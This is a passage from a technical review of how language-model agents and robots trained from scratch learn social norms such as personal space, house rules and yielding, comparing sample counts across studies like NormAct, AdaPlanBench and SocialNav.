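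The description raised compliance almost as much as the specific rule did (70.4%), so Gemini 3 Pro had evidently already learned most of these norms but missed the details that made them relevant. For example, a general norm about bedrooms doesn't help a planner that hasn't taken into account whose room the ball is in.

The comparison somewhat favours the description, because nobody checked whether the five retrieved norms were relevant to the scene, and a better search might have helped more. Some descriptions also contained hints about the norm. For example, the one for the private room included an instruction for the planner to consider whether it should enter even though the door was open.

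### A hundred images or one sentence

The trained generator, NormPredictor, is a small vision-language model with two billion parameters. Given a scene, it generates a short cue about the evidence and the norm as input for Gemini 3 Pro. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,100 artificial images, 100 for each task type. GPT-5.4 was given the norm and generated the text for each image, and the researchers screened the results.

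Each norm therefore had a hundred labelled examples, yet joint success was 46.0%, compared with 59.6% when a person stated the rule. The comparison is a little unfair to NormPredictor because it had to identify which norm applied. A person who states the rule has already identified the norm, and has to do so again for every new kind of scene.

NormPredictor identified the right norm in 67.3% of scenes, ranging from 34% for queues to 100% for giving priority to an elderly person. Even a correct cue sometimes helped little. In the private-room scenes, NormPredictor was right 94% of the time, but Gemini 3 Pro's joint success was only 16%. The researchers used one size of training set and tested only the eleven norms in it, so we don't know whether ten images per norm would have been enough, or whether the training would help with a norm outside the set. They did not test an agent trained from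 scratch.

### House rules that contradict custom

The norms in NormAct are familiar, so a stated rule may only cue a norm the planner has already learned. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would also follow a rule that went against custom. A vision-language model chooses what a simulated household robot says and does as it looks after people for a week. In one version, a Korean family celebrates the Lunar New Year and the robot receives explicit house rules.

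A model might pass this test just by knowing Korean customs. Kim and colleagues therefore reversed the rules in 11 episodes, for example by having the robot serve children before elders, and tested seven models. Models had passed with the original rule in 57 cases, and they also passed with the reversed rule in 56 of those. One sentence was enough to override the custom, at least when a model could already do the task.

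Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 each passed 87% of the 100 episodes about house rules, GPT-6 Astra passed 85% and GPT-5.6 Sol 77%. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, passed 37%, although the judge considered its intended response appropriate in 56%. It often wrote a reply without using the command that makes the robot speak. As with the small models in NormGym, some apparent failures to follow norms were therefore mistakes in operating the agent's body.

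These pass rates are higher than the joint success in NormAct, but the models are newer and the scenes differ. Kim and colleagues did not test an agent trained from scratch either.

### The same principles as a prompt and as a reward

A designer can also give a reinforcement learning agent a norm by writing it into the reward. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, did this with principles they also gave to language models as text. In their game, a pedestrian and a car approach the same crossing on fixed paths, and each player controls only their speed. Players start with 50 points and lose some by changing speed. Whoever crosses first gains 50. After a collision, the pedestrian ends with −150 and the car with −100.

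The researchers recorded 3,456 games between people and compared the successful ones with the rest. They arrived at three principles: the outcome should become predictable early, one player should press ahead while the other yields, and a player with an advantage (such as a higher starting speed) should usually go first. These principles don't forbid any particular action, so they are norms only in a loose sense.

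The language models received the principles in their prompt, with numerical thresholds. For the reinforcement learning agent, Yang and colleagues added three terms to the task reward at each step:

r = r_task + 0.01 · ΔW/100 − 0.01 · max(0, E − 5.27) − 0.02 · |S − 90|/90.

Here ΔW is the change in the two players' combined expected score, and E is the uncertainty about the outcome, accumulated since the start of the game. Each player has an angle that runs from 0° for pure self-interest to 90° for pure yielding, and S is the sum of the two angles. When one player presses ahead and the other gives way, S is close to 90° and the last penalty disappears. The formula has no separate term for advantage, which enters only through the unequal collision penalties in the task reward.

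The researchers then held a tournament among ten agents. Language models were too slow to play in real time, so a small network trained to copy the decisions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash played in its place. The reinforcement learning agent with the added terms earned the highest score for itself and the highest combined score for both players. The copy of the prompted language model was close behind on individual score. An agent trained on the task reward alone scored fairly well for itself but much less well for the pair. Its estimated risk of collision settled at about 15% during training, compared with 5% for the agent with the added terms. Some of that difference may be because Yang and colleagues also doubled the weight on collision risk in the version with the principles.

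This direct comparison concerns obedience rather than inferring norms from examples, because the researchers gave both agents the principles. The language model could use them as soon as it read them, while the reinforcement learning agent trained for 256,000 decisions. That agent also wasn't strictly trained from scratch, because it started with the weights of a network that had already learned to imitate human players.

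Networks that only imitated the human games are a better example of training from scratch. None did as well as the copy of the prompted language model. The network trained on only the best games did worse than those trained on a wider selection, possibly because the best games didn't include players recovering from a bad start.

This doesn't show that the language model needed fewer norm samples. The principles in its prompt came from an analysis of the same 3,456 games, and its uncertainty values came from a network trained on those games. The researchers had in effect done the learning and given the model a summary. The summary did help. In live games with 24 new participants, the agent and its human partner together scored nearly four times as much when the agent had the principles as when it had the plain prompt, and 43% more than two humans playing each other.

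### How many corrections does a rule take?

People often state a rule only after someone has broken it. In *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a language model plans a household task in text without knowing the user's preferences or what the house lacks. Each of the 307 tasks has about 22 hidden preferences, such as avoiding tools that produce a lot of heat, and about 20 practical limits, such as having no iron. The preferences work much like norms. Whenever a plan violates any preferences or limits, a simulated user corrects the model by naming the ones it violated, and the model tries again.

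GPT-5 encountered an average of 3.3 preferences per turn and took 6.2 turns per task. It violated a preference the user had already mentioned only about once every five tasks, so one correction per preference was usually enough. All ten models together averaged one such repeat every two tasks. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because a run stopped early if the model broke no new constraint for two turns in a row without finding a valid plan.

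Plans often met all the constraints but were still not good enough to count as successful. Gemini 3.1 Pro's final plan met them all in 91.2% of tasks but was successful in only 34.5%, while GPT-5's was successful in 67.8%. When the researchers repeated all the earlier corrections at every turn, three of the four models tested gained less than three percentage points in overall success, so forgetting was not the main problem.

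Whether a correction carries over to new objects matters just as much, because otherwise people have to repeat it for each object. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a method for robots that learn a reward from demonstrations. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance between the robot's cup of coffee and a laptop. If a person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", GPT-4o adds that distance to the list, broadens it to cover other electronic devices and removes features that don't seem relevant. The robot then learns the weight of each feature from the demonstrations.

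A simulated robot arm using FLEX learned the intended behaviour after one or two corrections. It kept that behaviour through five stages in which the objects on the table changed, so a rule about a laptop also protected a phone. Methods that could only add or only remove features needed more corrections and got worse as corrections accumulated. In a simpler grid world, when the task called only for broadening a feature, FLEX scored 0.91 and a method that could only add features scored 0.59, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best.

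All the methods in this comparison used a language model. The count also leaves out the demonstrations. Without demonstrations, the robot could learn that laptops matter but not whether to approach or avoid them. Corrections that twelve people later typed themselves also worked when combined with expert demonstrations on a real arm, although the researchers had told these people which preference to teach.

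Broadening a rule from laptops to electronics is a guess based on the language model's prior. The guess was right in these experiments, where the robot also had to keep a candle away from paper and a bowling ball away from glass. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that the method fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. If the owner didn't mind coffee near the phone, the robot would need another correction to undo the guess.

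Storing corrections can also reduce how many a robot needs on later tasks. In *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (2023), a language model extracts reusable knowledge from each correction and looks it up when a similar task or object appears. In the first round, the robot needed half as many corrections as one whose language model wrote control code directly. After two rounds, it needed few or none. Some corrections expressed preferences, while others adjusted a movement. This study also did not include an agent trained from scratch.

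### Comparisons with other learners

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) comes closest to counting the demonstrations that a language model saves. A robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The state is 19 numbers for the positions and rotations of these things and the robot's hand. A demonstration that curves around the laptop might be meant to avoid the laptop or, equally, to stay close to the person.

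GPT-4o reads the instruction that comes with each demonstration, such as "Stay away from the laptop", and marks the numbers that matter. Training then adds a penalty to the usual loss. For each state s, it is

Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|,

where mⱼ is 1 if GPT-4o marked number j as relevant and 0 otherwise, r is the learned reward, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same state with random noise added to number j. The penalty discourages any reward that changes when an irrelevant number changes. If the laptop is all that matters, the robot can no longer explain the curved path by the person's position.

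With these marks, the robot needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than earlier methods that also learn rewards from instructions and demonstrations, in a direct comparison on the same task. The comparison measures how much a stronger language model adds by pointing out what to attend to. It doesn't measure the full value of pretraining, because the reward model reads its instructions through a pretrained text encoder. The saving is in line with the Occam bound, where even odds on the true rule, rather than odds of one in a million, reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of 4.6.

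The reduction in corrections can be larger for physical skills. On a task with a coffee mug, the robot in *OopsieRecover* succeeded 84% of the time after 8 corrections, while a robot trained to imitate the person's interventions succeeded 28% of the time after three times as many. The corrections concerned how to handle the mug, and neither robot had to learn a norm.

Agents without a modern language model can also learn from a single remark. In *Guiding Policies with Language via Meta-Learning* (2018), an agent learned to use verbal corrections by practising on many tasks. When it then had to push an object to a new place, it needed only one correction to outperform an agent that received just an instruction. One was enough because the agent had already received a great many corrections on other tasks, much as a language model has already read a great deal of text.

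A correction in words also has to reach a part of the robot that can use it. In *Spotter* (2026), a vision-language model looked at a robot's failed grasp and wrote advice for the next attempt. Given three attempts to follow the advice, the robot's policy did only slightly better than when it retried with a different random seed. One of the policies couldn't accept any instruction outside the set it had trained on. These failures involved grasping, but the same could happen with a norm. If someone tells a cleaning robot not to enter a meeting room while people are in there, a language-model planner can change the robot's route, but a policy that turns camera images directly into movements might drive in anyway.

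## How many demonstrations does a robot need to navigate politely among people?

Researchers in social robot navigation usually want a robot not only to avoid hitting people but also to stay out of their personal space, go around groups instead of through them, yield when paths cross, and keep to the customary side. They have tried to teach these norms both with hours of recorded driving and with a few lines of text, so the field should be useful for comparing the two kinds of agent. However, none of the studies below increased the number of demonstrations until a robot met a fixed standard.

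### How do researchers score politeness?

Personal space is the easiest of these norms to define. A transition is a violation if it brings the robot within some distance d of a person, but researchers choose very different values of d. *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (Fang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) counts the seconds a robot spends within 0.25 metres of anyone. *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Wang, Wang and Min, 2022) uses 0.3 metres, and *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.2 metres. A robot that passes someone at half a metre violates only the 1.2-metre version. A person who walks up to a stationary robot also adds to the violation count, although the robot did nothing wrong.

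Fang and colleagues define social zones for groups, such as the space between two people talking or between a photographer and the person posing. They record how long the robot is inside a zone and how much of the zone it covers. They also draw a 1.8-metre square around a person on a ladder, in case the person falls.

Whether a robot yielded to someone depends on which of them would have reached the crossing point first, so researchers often ask the people involved. In *VLM-Social-Nav*, Song, Liang and colleagues (2024) had participants rate statements such as "The robot slowed down and stopped to let me pass" from 1 to 5. The researchers also expected the robot to pass people on the right, but neither their questionnaire nor their collision counts recorded which side it took.

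Most of these studies don't report joint success. "Success" often means only that the robot arrived without a collision, even if it drove between people who were talking to each other.

### Copying human drivers

Many of these projects use SCAND, a set of recordings that Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022) describe in *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*. Four people steered two robots, one wheeled and one legged, by joystick around the campus of the University of Texas at Austin. The 138 trajectories total 8.7 hours and 25 miles.

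Tags list the social situations in each trajectory. Seventy-four trajectories involve moving with traffic, but only 15 involve a narrow doorway and 6 a blind corner. Any one norm therefore has well below 138 demonstrations. Six trajectories show the robot crossing a queue of people. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm, which assumes flawless demonstrators, would infer from one such recording that crossing a queue is allowed.

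The demonstrators also had different styles. Given ten seconds of data from a route that two people had both driven, a network identified the driver correctly 74% of the time. A policy that copies several drivers may therefore learn a mixture of their styles.

Karnan and colleagues trained a policy on SCAND with behaviour cloning. According to *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), people judged a robot with such a policy to be safer and more socially compliant than one with a standard planner. Several hours of demonstrated driving can therefore be enough to improve on a planner given no examples of the norm, but this comparison doesn't show how performance changes with the number of demonstrations.

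Reinforcement learning can't use the recordings as they are. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey, notes that SCAND contains no rewards and that nobody had used it for deep reinforcement learning in social navigation. A recording also shows what happened when the operator turned left, but not what would have happened if the robot had gone straight.

### Asking people which of two drives they prefer

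It is usually easier to recognise polite driving than to demonstrate it. Wang, Wang and Min therefore trained a simulated robot from scratch on people's preferences. Ten raters compared pairs of driving segments, each about 15 seconds long, and could prefer either one or call it a tie. A network learned a reward R from their answers by assuming that

P(segment 1 preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂),

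where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two segments. The robot then learned to maximise this reward. To save human effort, the algorithm asked about the pairs whose outcome it was least able to predict.

The raters made 1,500 comparisons, and the researchers also provided 500 demonstrations by steering the simulated robot with a keyboard. The raters could judge the demonstrations too, so a clumsy one did less damage than it would in behaviour cloning. Watching every segment at normal speed would take 12.5 hours, longer than all of SCAND.

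In a simulated crowd of 15 people, the robot spent 4.8% of its time within 0.3 metres of someone, compared with 6.1% without the demonstrations or the initial exploration phase. The best of three agents with a hand-written reward spent 25.1% of its time that close and took longer to reach the goal.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the hand-written reward, which penalised the robot only for coming within 0.2 metres of a person. The other agents therefore had no reason to avoid distances between 0.2 and 0.3 metres, which the test still counted as violations. Wang, Wang and Min used 1,500 comparisons throughout, so the robot may have needed fewer.

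### Practising in scenes from internet videos

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues combined recordings of real people with reinforcement learning. They collected 44 videos that people had filmed while walking through cities. Pretrained vision models estimated where the ground was walkable and where each pedestrian went. The researchers used these estimates to build a simulator in which the pedestrians repeat their recorded movements while the robot can choose its own path.

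The training videos provided 6,075 episodes, or 33.8 hours. The robot's policy started from random weights and practised for 30 million steps, equivalent to about 830 hours of walking. It received a reward for moving towards the goal and a penalty for collisions. In 2,155 episodes from other cities, it reached the goal without a collision 91.4% of the time. A policy trained only to imitate the person holding the camera succeeded 55.3% of the time.

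This is a direct comparison on the same videos, but the demonstrations were not a good guide in this simulator. When the researchers replayed the walkers' own routes, only 72% of episodes were free of collisions, so even a robot that copied those routes perfectly would have scored about 72%. Behaviour cloning also suffers from the accumulating errors that Liu and colleagues describe.

Starting reinforcement learning from the imitation policy gave 90.0%, so the demonstrations saved nothing once the robot could practise. The amount of video did matter:

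| Share of training videos | Approximate length | Success | Episodes with a pedestrian collision | Time within 1.2 m of a person, per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8 hours | 81.8% | 13.5% | 0.28 s |
| 50% | 17 hours | 88.2% | 5.0% | 0.24 s |
| 100% | 34 hours | 91.4% | 4.4% | 0.19 s |

If the norm is to avoid bumping into people, the table is a short learning curve. With a violation limit of 5% and a success floor of 85%, n* is between 8 and 17 hours of video. Doubling the video again to 34 hours reduced collisions by only 0.6 percentage points. The video supplied realistic crowds to practise among, but the norm itself came from a penalty the researchers programmed, so these hours are not hours of demonstration.

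The reward had no terms for personal space, groups or passing on the right. When the researchers added a penalty for coming within 1.2 metres of a person, success fell to 85.0%, and the robot spent more time within that distance (0.42 seconds per episode). More video can therefore make a robot better at avoiding collisions, but the experiment doesn't show that more video would teach it any of the subtler norms.

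After longer training, the policy also worked outside its simulator, with a joint success rate of 95% (19 of 20 trials) on a real four-legged robot. A conventional planner succeeded in 8 of 20. A trial counted as a success only if the robot reached its goal without hitting an obstacle or coming within 0.3 metres of a pedestrian. The 0.3-metre limit is a modest version of the personal-space norm.

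### Rules in a prompt instead of demonstrations

In 2024, Song and colleagues tested whether a vision-language model could replace the demonstrations. Their system, VLM-Social-Nav, uses a conventional motion planner that picks the speed and turning rate with the lowest cost:

C = α C_goal + β C_obstacle + γ C_social.

The weights α, β and γ determine how much progress, obstacles and politeness count. When a detector sees a person, a door or a gesture, the system sends the camera image to GPT-4V, an early vision-language model. GPT-4V replies with a direction (left, straight or right) and a change of speed. The social cost is the weighted difference between this advice and the action under consideration:

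C_social = w₁ |v − v_advice| + w₂ |ω − ω_advice|,

where v is the speed and ω the turning rate. The planner can still reject the advice if following it would mean hitting a wall.

The system used no demonstrations, but the rules in its prompt, such as moving to the right when passing someone, count as norm samples. Like Yang and colleagues' crossing game, the experiment tests whether the system follows stated norms more than whether it recalls them. Song and colleagues suggest that one could adapt the system to a country where people walk on the left by changing the rule in the prompt. A policy trained on SCAND would need new recordings to make the same change.

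They compared the system with behaviour cloning on SCAND and with the same planner without the social cost. Seven people took part in each of four indoor scenarios and met each robot three times, which makes 21 runs per method and scenario. The percentages in the paper correspond to these counts:

| Scenario | Behaviour cloning: successes, collisions | Planner alone: successes, collisions | VLM-Social-Nav: successes, collisions |
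|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting head-on | 8, 9 | 21, 6 | 21, 3 |
| Meeting head-on, person signals stop | 0, 14 | 0, 4 | 21, 0 |
| Crossing paths | 7, 6 | 19, 4 | 21, 1 |
| Narrow doorway | 9, 8 | 21, 8 | 21, 2 |

A run succeeds if the robot reaches the goal or, in the scenario with the signal, reacts to the signal. A run can count as both a success and a collision, and collisions include cases where an experimenter had to intervene. VLM-Social-Nav succeeded in all 84 runs and, if the norm is not to collide with anyone, also followed the norm in 78 of them (93%). Behaviour cloning succeeded in only 24 of 84 runs, so it did both in at most 29%.

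Most of this gap comes from the planner rather than the language model. Excluding the scenario with the signal, the planner alone, which also had no norm samples, succeeded in 61 of 63 runs, compared with 24 for behaviour cloning. Adding GPT-4V raised successes only to 63, though it reduced collisions from 18 to 6. The behaviour-cloning robot had no planner to bring it back to its route, and it often failed because it swerved around a person and never returned.

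The methods also used different sensors. The planner on its own used only a laser scanner, so it couldn't respond to a hand signal. VLM-Social-Nav added a camera, an object detector and GPT-4V. The policy that Karnan and colleagues had trained on SCAND used laser scans drawn as an overhead map. Its training data came from a legged robot, but Song and colleagues tested it on a small wheeled one. This may be why people preferred behaviour cloning to a standard planner in the earlier test but rated it well below one in Song and colleagues' study. Because that study compared complete systems, it can't show how many demonstrations GPT-4V replaced.

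VLM-Social-Nav did worse when Fang and colleagues staged more complicated encounters, with three trials per method in each of four scenes. In a scene with two people talking as they walked, it never entered the space between them, but only because it stopped and turned on the spot in front of another pedestrian. In all three trials, it failed to reach the goal within 90 seconds. It also got stuck beside a queue at a vending machine.

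The agents without a language model had trouble too. One trained with reinforcement learning hit the ladder in one scene and ran out of time in the other three. ViNT, a navigation network whose training data included SCAND, spent 12 seconds inside the danger zone around the ladder.

Fang and colleagues' own robot reached its goals without entering a social zone. A planner proposes three to six routes, and a vision-language model with seven billion parameters picks the most polite one. They fine-tuned this model on 4,851 images from SCAND, using GPT-4o to choose the preferred route in each. They used the human operators' driving only to set a rough direction for the goal. In effect, the small model learned which routes are polite from a larger model, which had learned this in pretraining. The robot also had a module that predicted where people would walk, so its success wasn't due to the language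 model alone.

### What can 265 labelled scenes teach?

A language model that already knows the norms may still benefit from a few examples of how people apply them. In *E-SocialNav*, Xiao, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 2.7 billion parameters on 265 images of a robot among pedestrians. Each image came with five questions and human answers. The most important question was what the robot should do next. The images and answers came from a larger collection that Payandeh, Song and colleagues (2025) created for *Social-LLaVA*, mainly by annotating scenes from SCAND.

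Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the human answer. A further stage, direct preference optimisation, pairs the human answer y⁺ with a version y⁻ that contains a deliberate mistake, such as "continue" instead of "stop". The loss for each pair is

L = −log σ(β [log P(y⁺) − log P(y⁻)]),

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The loss falls as the human answer becomes more likely relative to the altered one.

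The test used 60 other images and counted how often the model's recommended action exactly matched the human one:

| Model | Norm samples | Matching actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 25 of 60 (41.7%) |
| GPT-4o | None | 27 of 60 (45.0%) |
| E-SocialNav, ordinary fine-tuning only | 265 scenes | 26 of 60 (43.3%) |
| Social-LLaVA | About 2,000 scenes | 29 of 60 (48.3%) |
| E-SocialNav, both stages | 265 scenes | 33 of 60 (55.0%) |

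With only 60 test images, each of these percentages has a standard error of about six points, so a lead of six images over GPT-4o could be due to chance. If the difference is real, the table shows how much the training method matters. The second stage added seven correct actions using the same scenes and human answers, so the improvement came from using the norm samples more efficiently.

An exact match is also a strict test of politeness. In one scene, E-SocialNav recommended stopping where the annotator wanted a slow left turn, though a pedestrian might have been happy with either. E-SocialNav had seen 265 examples of how these annotators answered and GPT-4o had seen none, so part of what the small model learned may have been the annotators' habits.

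The study compared only pretrained models and did not use them to control a robot. It shows that a small pretrained model can catch up with a large one from 2024 after a few hundred norm samples, but it does not measure how many samples a network with random weights would need.

### Adding social reasoning to four million trajectories

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SocialNav*, used far more data. Their model combines a vision-language model with three billion parameters and a network that turns its internal representations into a path. The norm is to stay on pavements, crossings and other permitted areas, and off lawns and driveways. They measured compliance over 180 simulated journeys:

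distance compliance = distance travelled in permitted areas / total distance, if the robot succeeds, and 0 if it fails.

Time compliance works the same way with seconds. Success means coming within three metres of the goal with fewer than three collisions. Because failed journeys score 0, a robot can't get a good compliance score by standing still. But the score also rises whenever the robot reaches more goals, even if it is no more careful about where it goes. Dividing it by the success rate gives the average compliance on successful journeys, which is the last column here:

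| Training data | Success | Distance compliance | Distance compliance on successful journeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340,000 robot trajectories | 65.0% | 58.0% | 89% |
| + 2.0 million trajectories from videos | 76.7% | 62.9% | 82% |
| + 1.7 million simulated trajectories | 82.2% | 69.8% | 85% |
| + social-reasoning data | 84.4% | 78.2% | 93% |
| + reinforcement learning | 86.1% | 82.5% | 96% |

The social-reasoning data raised distance compliance by 8.4 percentage points and time compliance by 10.2. Most of that gain remains in the last column, so the robot became more careful. The two million extra walking demonstrations from video raised the overall score only because the robot reached more goals, and it strayed from permitted areas more than before on the journeys it completed.

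Reinforcement learning with a reward for staying clear of forbidden areas helped only after training on the social-reasoning data. Without that training, it lowered distance compliance from 69.8% to 68.1%.

The social-reasoning data include 1.2 million images in which annotators outlined the permitted areas, 825,000 explanations written by a larger language model, and a million general questions about images. The pretrained model therefore used more labelled norm samples than any other agent in this section. Guo and colleagues added all three kinds of data at once, so nobody knows how much a thousand outlined images would have helped.

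Their study also contains the closest thing to a fair comparison between the two kinds of agent. They trained three smaller navigation networks, including ViNT, on the same 340,000 robot trajectories as the first version of SocialNav, which is built on a vision-language model. SocialNav succeeded on more journeys (65%, compared with 41% to 46% for the smaller networks) and had higher distance compliance (58%, compared with 27% to 31%). Its compliance was also higher on successful journeys, at 89% compared with 61% to 72%.

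Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to SocialNav's architecture, but SocialNav also benefited from its vision-language model's pretraining and is much larger. They describe all four models as trained only on the robot data, which leaves out that pretraining and may also leave out pretrained parts of the other networks. Training one architecture with and without pretraining would separate these explanations.

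### Can vision-language models read a social scene?

A robot that knows it should yield still needs to recognize who is about to cross its path. *SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability with 4,968 multiple-choice questions about 60 crowded scenes from SCAND. Some questions are about positions and movements, such as whether a person ends up closer to the robot, and others are about social relations, such as whether the robot is avoiding, following or yielding to someone. At least five people answered the questions for each scene.

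People often disagreed, so Munje and colleagues measured how likely an answer was to match that of a randomly chosen respondent:

agreement = (1/N) Σ (share of respondents who gave the same answer to question q),

where the sum runs over all N questions. Always giving the most popular answer yields 0.74, the highest possible score.

| Source of answers | All questions | Social questions |
|---|---|---|
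| Most popular human answer | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| o4-mini | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Average person | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The best model, o4-mini, agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other, but it did worse than a set of simple rules. The rules used estimated coordinates for every pedestrian, while the models had to read positions from annotated images and an overhead map. Yielding was particularly difficult. In 57% of the cases where o4-mini answered that the robot was yielding to someone, no respondent had given that answer. These models all date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

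Munje and colleagues also asked models to choose the robot's next position from several marked points. With no added information, o4-mini picked the same point as the human operator 36% of the time. Adding people's answers to two of the questions about the scene to its prompt raised this to 46%, while adding its own answers raised it only to 39%. Similarly, in NormAct, a description of the relevant evidence helped Gemini 3 Pro almost as much as a statement of the rule. A better description of where people are standing may help these models more than another demonstration of polite behavior.

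### Which of these results can be compared?

| Study and agent | Norm samples | Pretraining | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, behaviour cloning | 138 demonstrations (8.7 hours) | None reported | 84 indoor encounters | 29% success, 44% collisions |
| Same study, VLM-Social-Nav | Rules in the prompt | GPT-4V | Same encounters | 100% success, 7% collisions |
| Wang, Wang and Min | 500 demonstrations, 1,500 comparisons | None | Simulated crowds of 5 to 15 | Too close for 1.8% to 4.8% of the time |
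| Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Collision penalties during 30 million steps | Vision models only | 2,155 simulated episodes | 91.4% success |
| Same study, imitation | 33.8 hours of walking | Vision models only | Same episodes | 55.3% success |
| Fang and colleagues | 4,851 route choices by GPT-4o | Vision-language model | 12 staged encounters | No time in social zones |
| Xiao and colleagues, E-SocialNav | 265 labelled scenes | Small language model and image encoder | 60 images | 55.0% matching actions |
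| Same study, GPT-4o | None | GPT-4o | Same images | 45.0% matching actions |
| Guo and colleagues, SocialNav on robot data | 340,000 trajectories | Vision-language model | 180 simulated journeys | 58.0% distance compliance |
| Same study, ViNT | The same 340,000 trajectories | Unclear | Same journeys | 31.4% distance compliance |
| Munje and colleagues, o4-mini | None | o4-mini | 4,968 questions | 0.62 agreement with people |

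Results can be compared only within a study, where the rows share a test, and even then with the reservations above about planners, sensors and model size. The 100% for VLM-Social-Nav includes runs with collisions and comes from encounters with one person at a time, while the 91.4% for reinforcement learning excludes collisions and comes from busy streets where the pedestrians don't react to the robot. The demonstration counts aren't comparable either, because a SCAND trajectory lasts almost four minutes on average, whereas Guo and colleagues count each trip to a chosen goal point as a trajectory. Their 340,000 trajectories also include material from SCAND.

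Only three studies, by Song, Fang and Guo and their colleagues, test agents with and without a language model on the same task, and none gives a value for the ratio R. Song and colleagues' VLM-Social-Nav used no demonstrations, so R is undefined. Fang and colleagues compared finished systems with different training histories. Guo and colleagues gave their agents equal numbers of demonstrations and measured how well each performed. To find R, they would have had to reduce the number of demonstrations given to SocialNav until it performed no better than ViNT.

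## What makes these comparisons hard to interpret?

Suppose a language-model agent needs ten examples to learn a norm and an agent trained from scratch needs 200. The language model may learn faster, but at least eight other differences could also produce the gap. Most of them favour the language model, and some can favour either agent. Researchers have measured the size of only a few.

### Was the norm in the pretraining data?

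A test of a familiar norm may measure recall instead of inference. Contamination, where the training data includes the benchmark itself, causes the same problem and is harder to spot. Robot recordings can contaminate a test as well as text. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PIG-Nav*, pretrained a navigation model on public datasets that include SCAND. They tested it elsewhere, but a later test on SCAND scenes would reuse its training data.

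Models can't have read an invented norm in training before it is published, but later models might have. Li and colleagues print all fifty NormGym norms in an appendix, so this risk applies to models trained after November 2026. If reading the list raised the true norm's prior weight from one in a million to one in fifty, then by a rough estimate from the Occam bound, the number of labelled cases that suffice would fall from 169 to 70. The model would still have to work out which of the fifty norms applied, so GPT-5.6 Sol would probably gain less from the list than the 46.7 points it gained from being told the norm.

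Contamination can also make a language model look worse. Complete solutions to the Infocom games have circulated for decades. A model that had memorised one would get further in the game, but it would also copy the thefts and killings in it. Outsiders can't search the training data of the leading closed models, and nobody seems to have measured how much contamination affects norm learning.

### What did the pretraining cost?

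These studies count only the examples an agent sees during the experiment, which favours the language model. It has already been trained on an enormous amount of text about how people behave. Its developers have usually also given it safety training, which rewards answers that human raters approve of or that follow written principles. Many of those answers are themselves examples of norms, and companies rarely publish how many they used.

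One way to include it is to spread the cost over all the norms the model later learns:

amortised cost per norm = P/K + n,

where P is the number of samples used in pretraining and safety training, K is the number of norms learned afterwards, and n is the number of new samples for each norm. An agent trained from scratch has no P. If it needs m samples per norm, the language model is cheaper overall once

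K > P / (m − n).

The result depends almost entirely on which pretraining samples are counted in P. In the invented cleaning robot example, the robot with a language model needed 10 samples to reach the 10% limit, and the robot trained from scratch needed 200. Suppose the language model's training text contained a million passages about when to leave people alone. If each robot learns only one norm, the first uses 1,000,010 samples in total and the second uses 200. Their totals are equal at about 5,300 norms, and after a million norms the robot with the language model averages 11 samples per norm. But if every word in a corpus of ten trillion words counts as a sample, the totals aren't equal until about 53 billion norms.

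In the text-game studies, the agent with true labels and a penalty uses up to 75,000 labels per game, so by the 23rd game it could have used more labels than GALAD's 1.7 million moral judgements. This calculation counts only labels and combines two separate studies whose agents did not reach the same level of compliance.

Whether someone choosing a robot should care about P is debatable. A building manager can argue that the money is already spent and that only new burdens matter to her, such as supervised shifts and interrupted meetings. Hu, Van Durme and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting*, similarly care about sample efficiency because interacting with people or resetting physical systems is costly. Old data may also be much easier to collect than new data. Tian, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *DR-VLA*, point out that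 robot demonstrations require skilled operators and safety oversight, whereas videos of people walking are easy to obtain.

The case for counting P is that a low n may be weak evidence of how well an agent learns. A model that has read a million remarks about interruptions may need only one more to learn a norm about them, yet be slow to learn a norm nobody has written about. Replacing an old model with a new one also means paying for pretraining again. Running a large model costs money too. ARC Prize puts the cost of GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 at $26,000. On the other hand, agents trained from scratch have hidden costs, such as building the simulator they practise in.

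For the building manager, n and the running costs are the right numbers to compare. But a researcher who claims that language models learn more efficiently has to account for P, because the experiment's sample counts alone can't support that claim.

### Different inputs and actions

In NormGym, a Q-network receives between 553 and 585 numbers, depending on how many agents the scene can hold. Of these, 495 describe the map as three grids of 11 by 15 cells. The language model receives an image and a text description, and it already links the word "door" to what it learned about leaving a room from its training text. The Q-network has to learn what the numbers in its grids mean during training.

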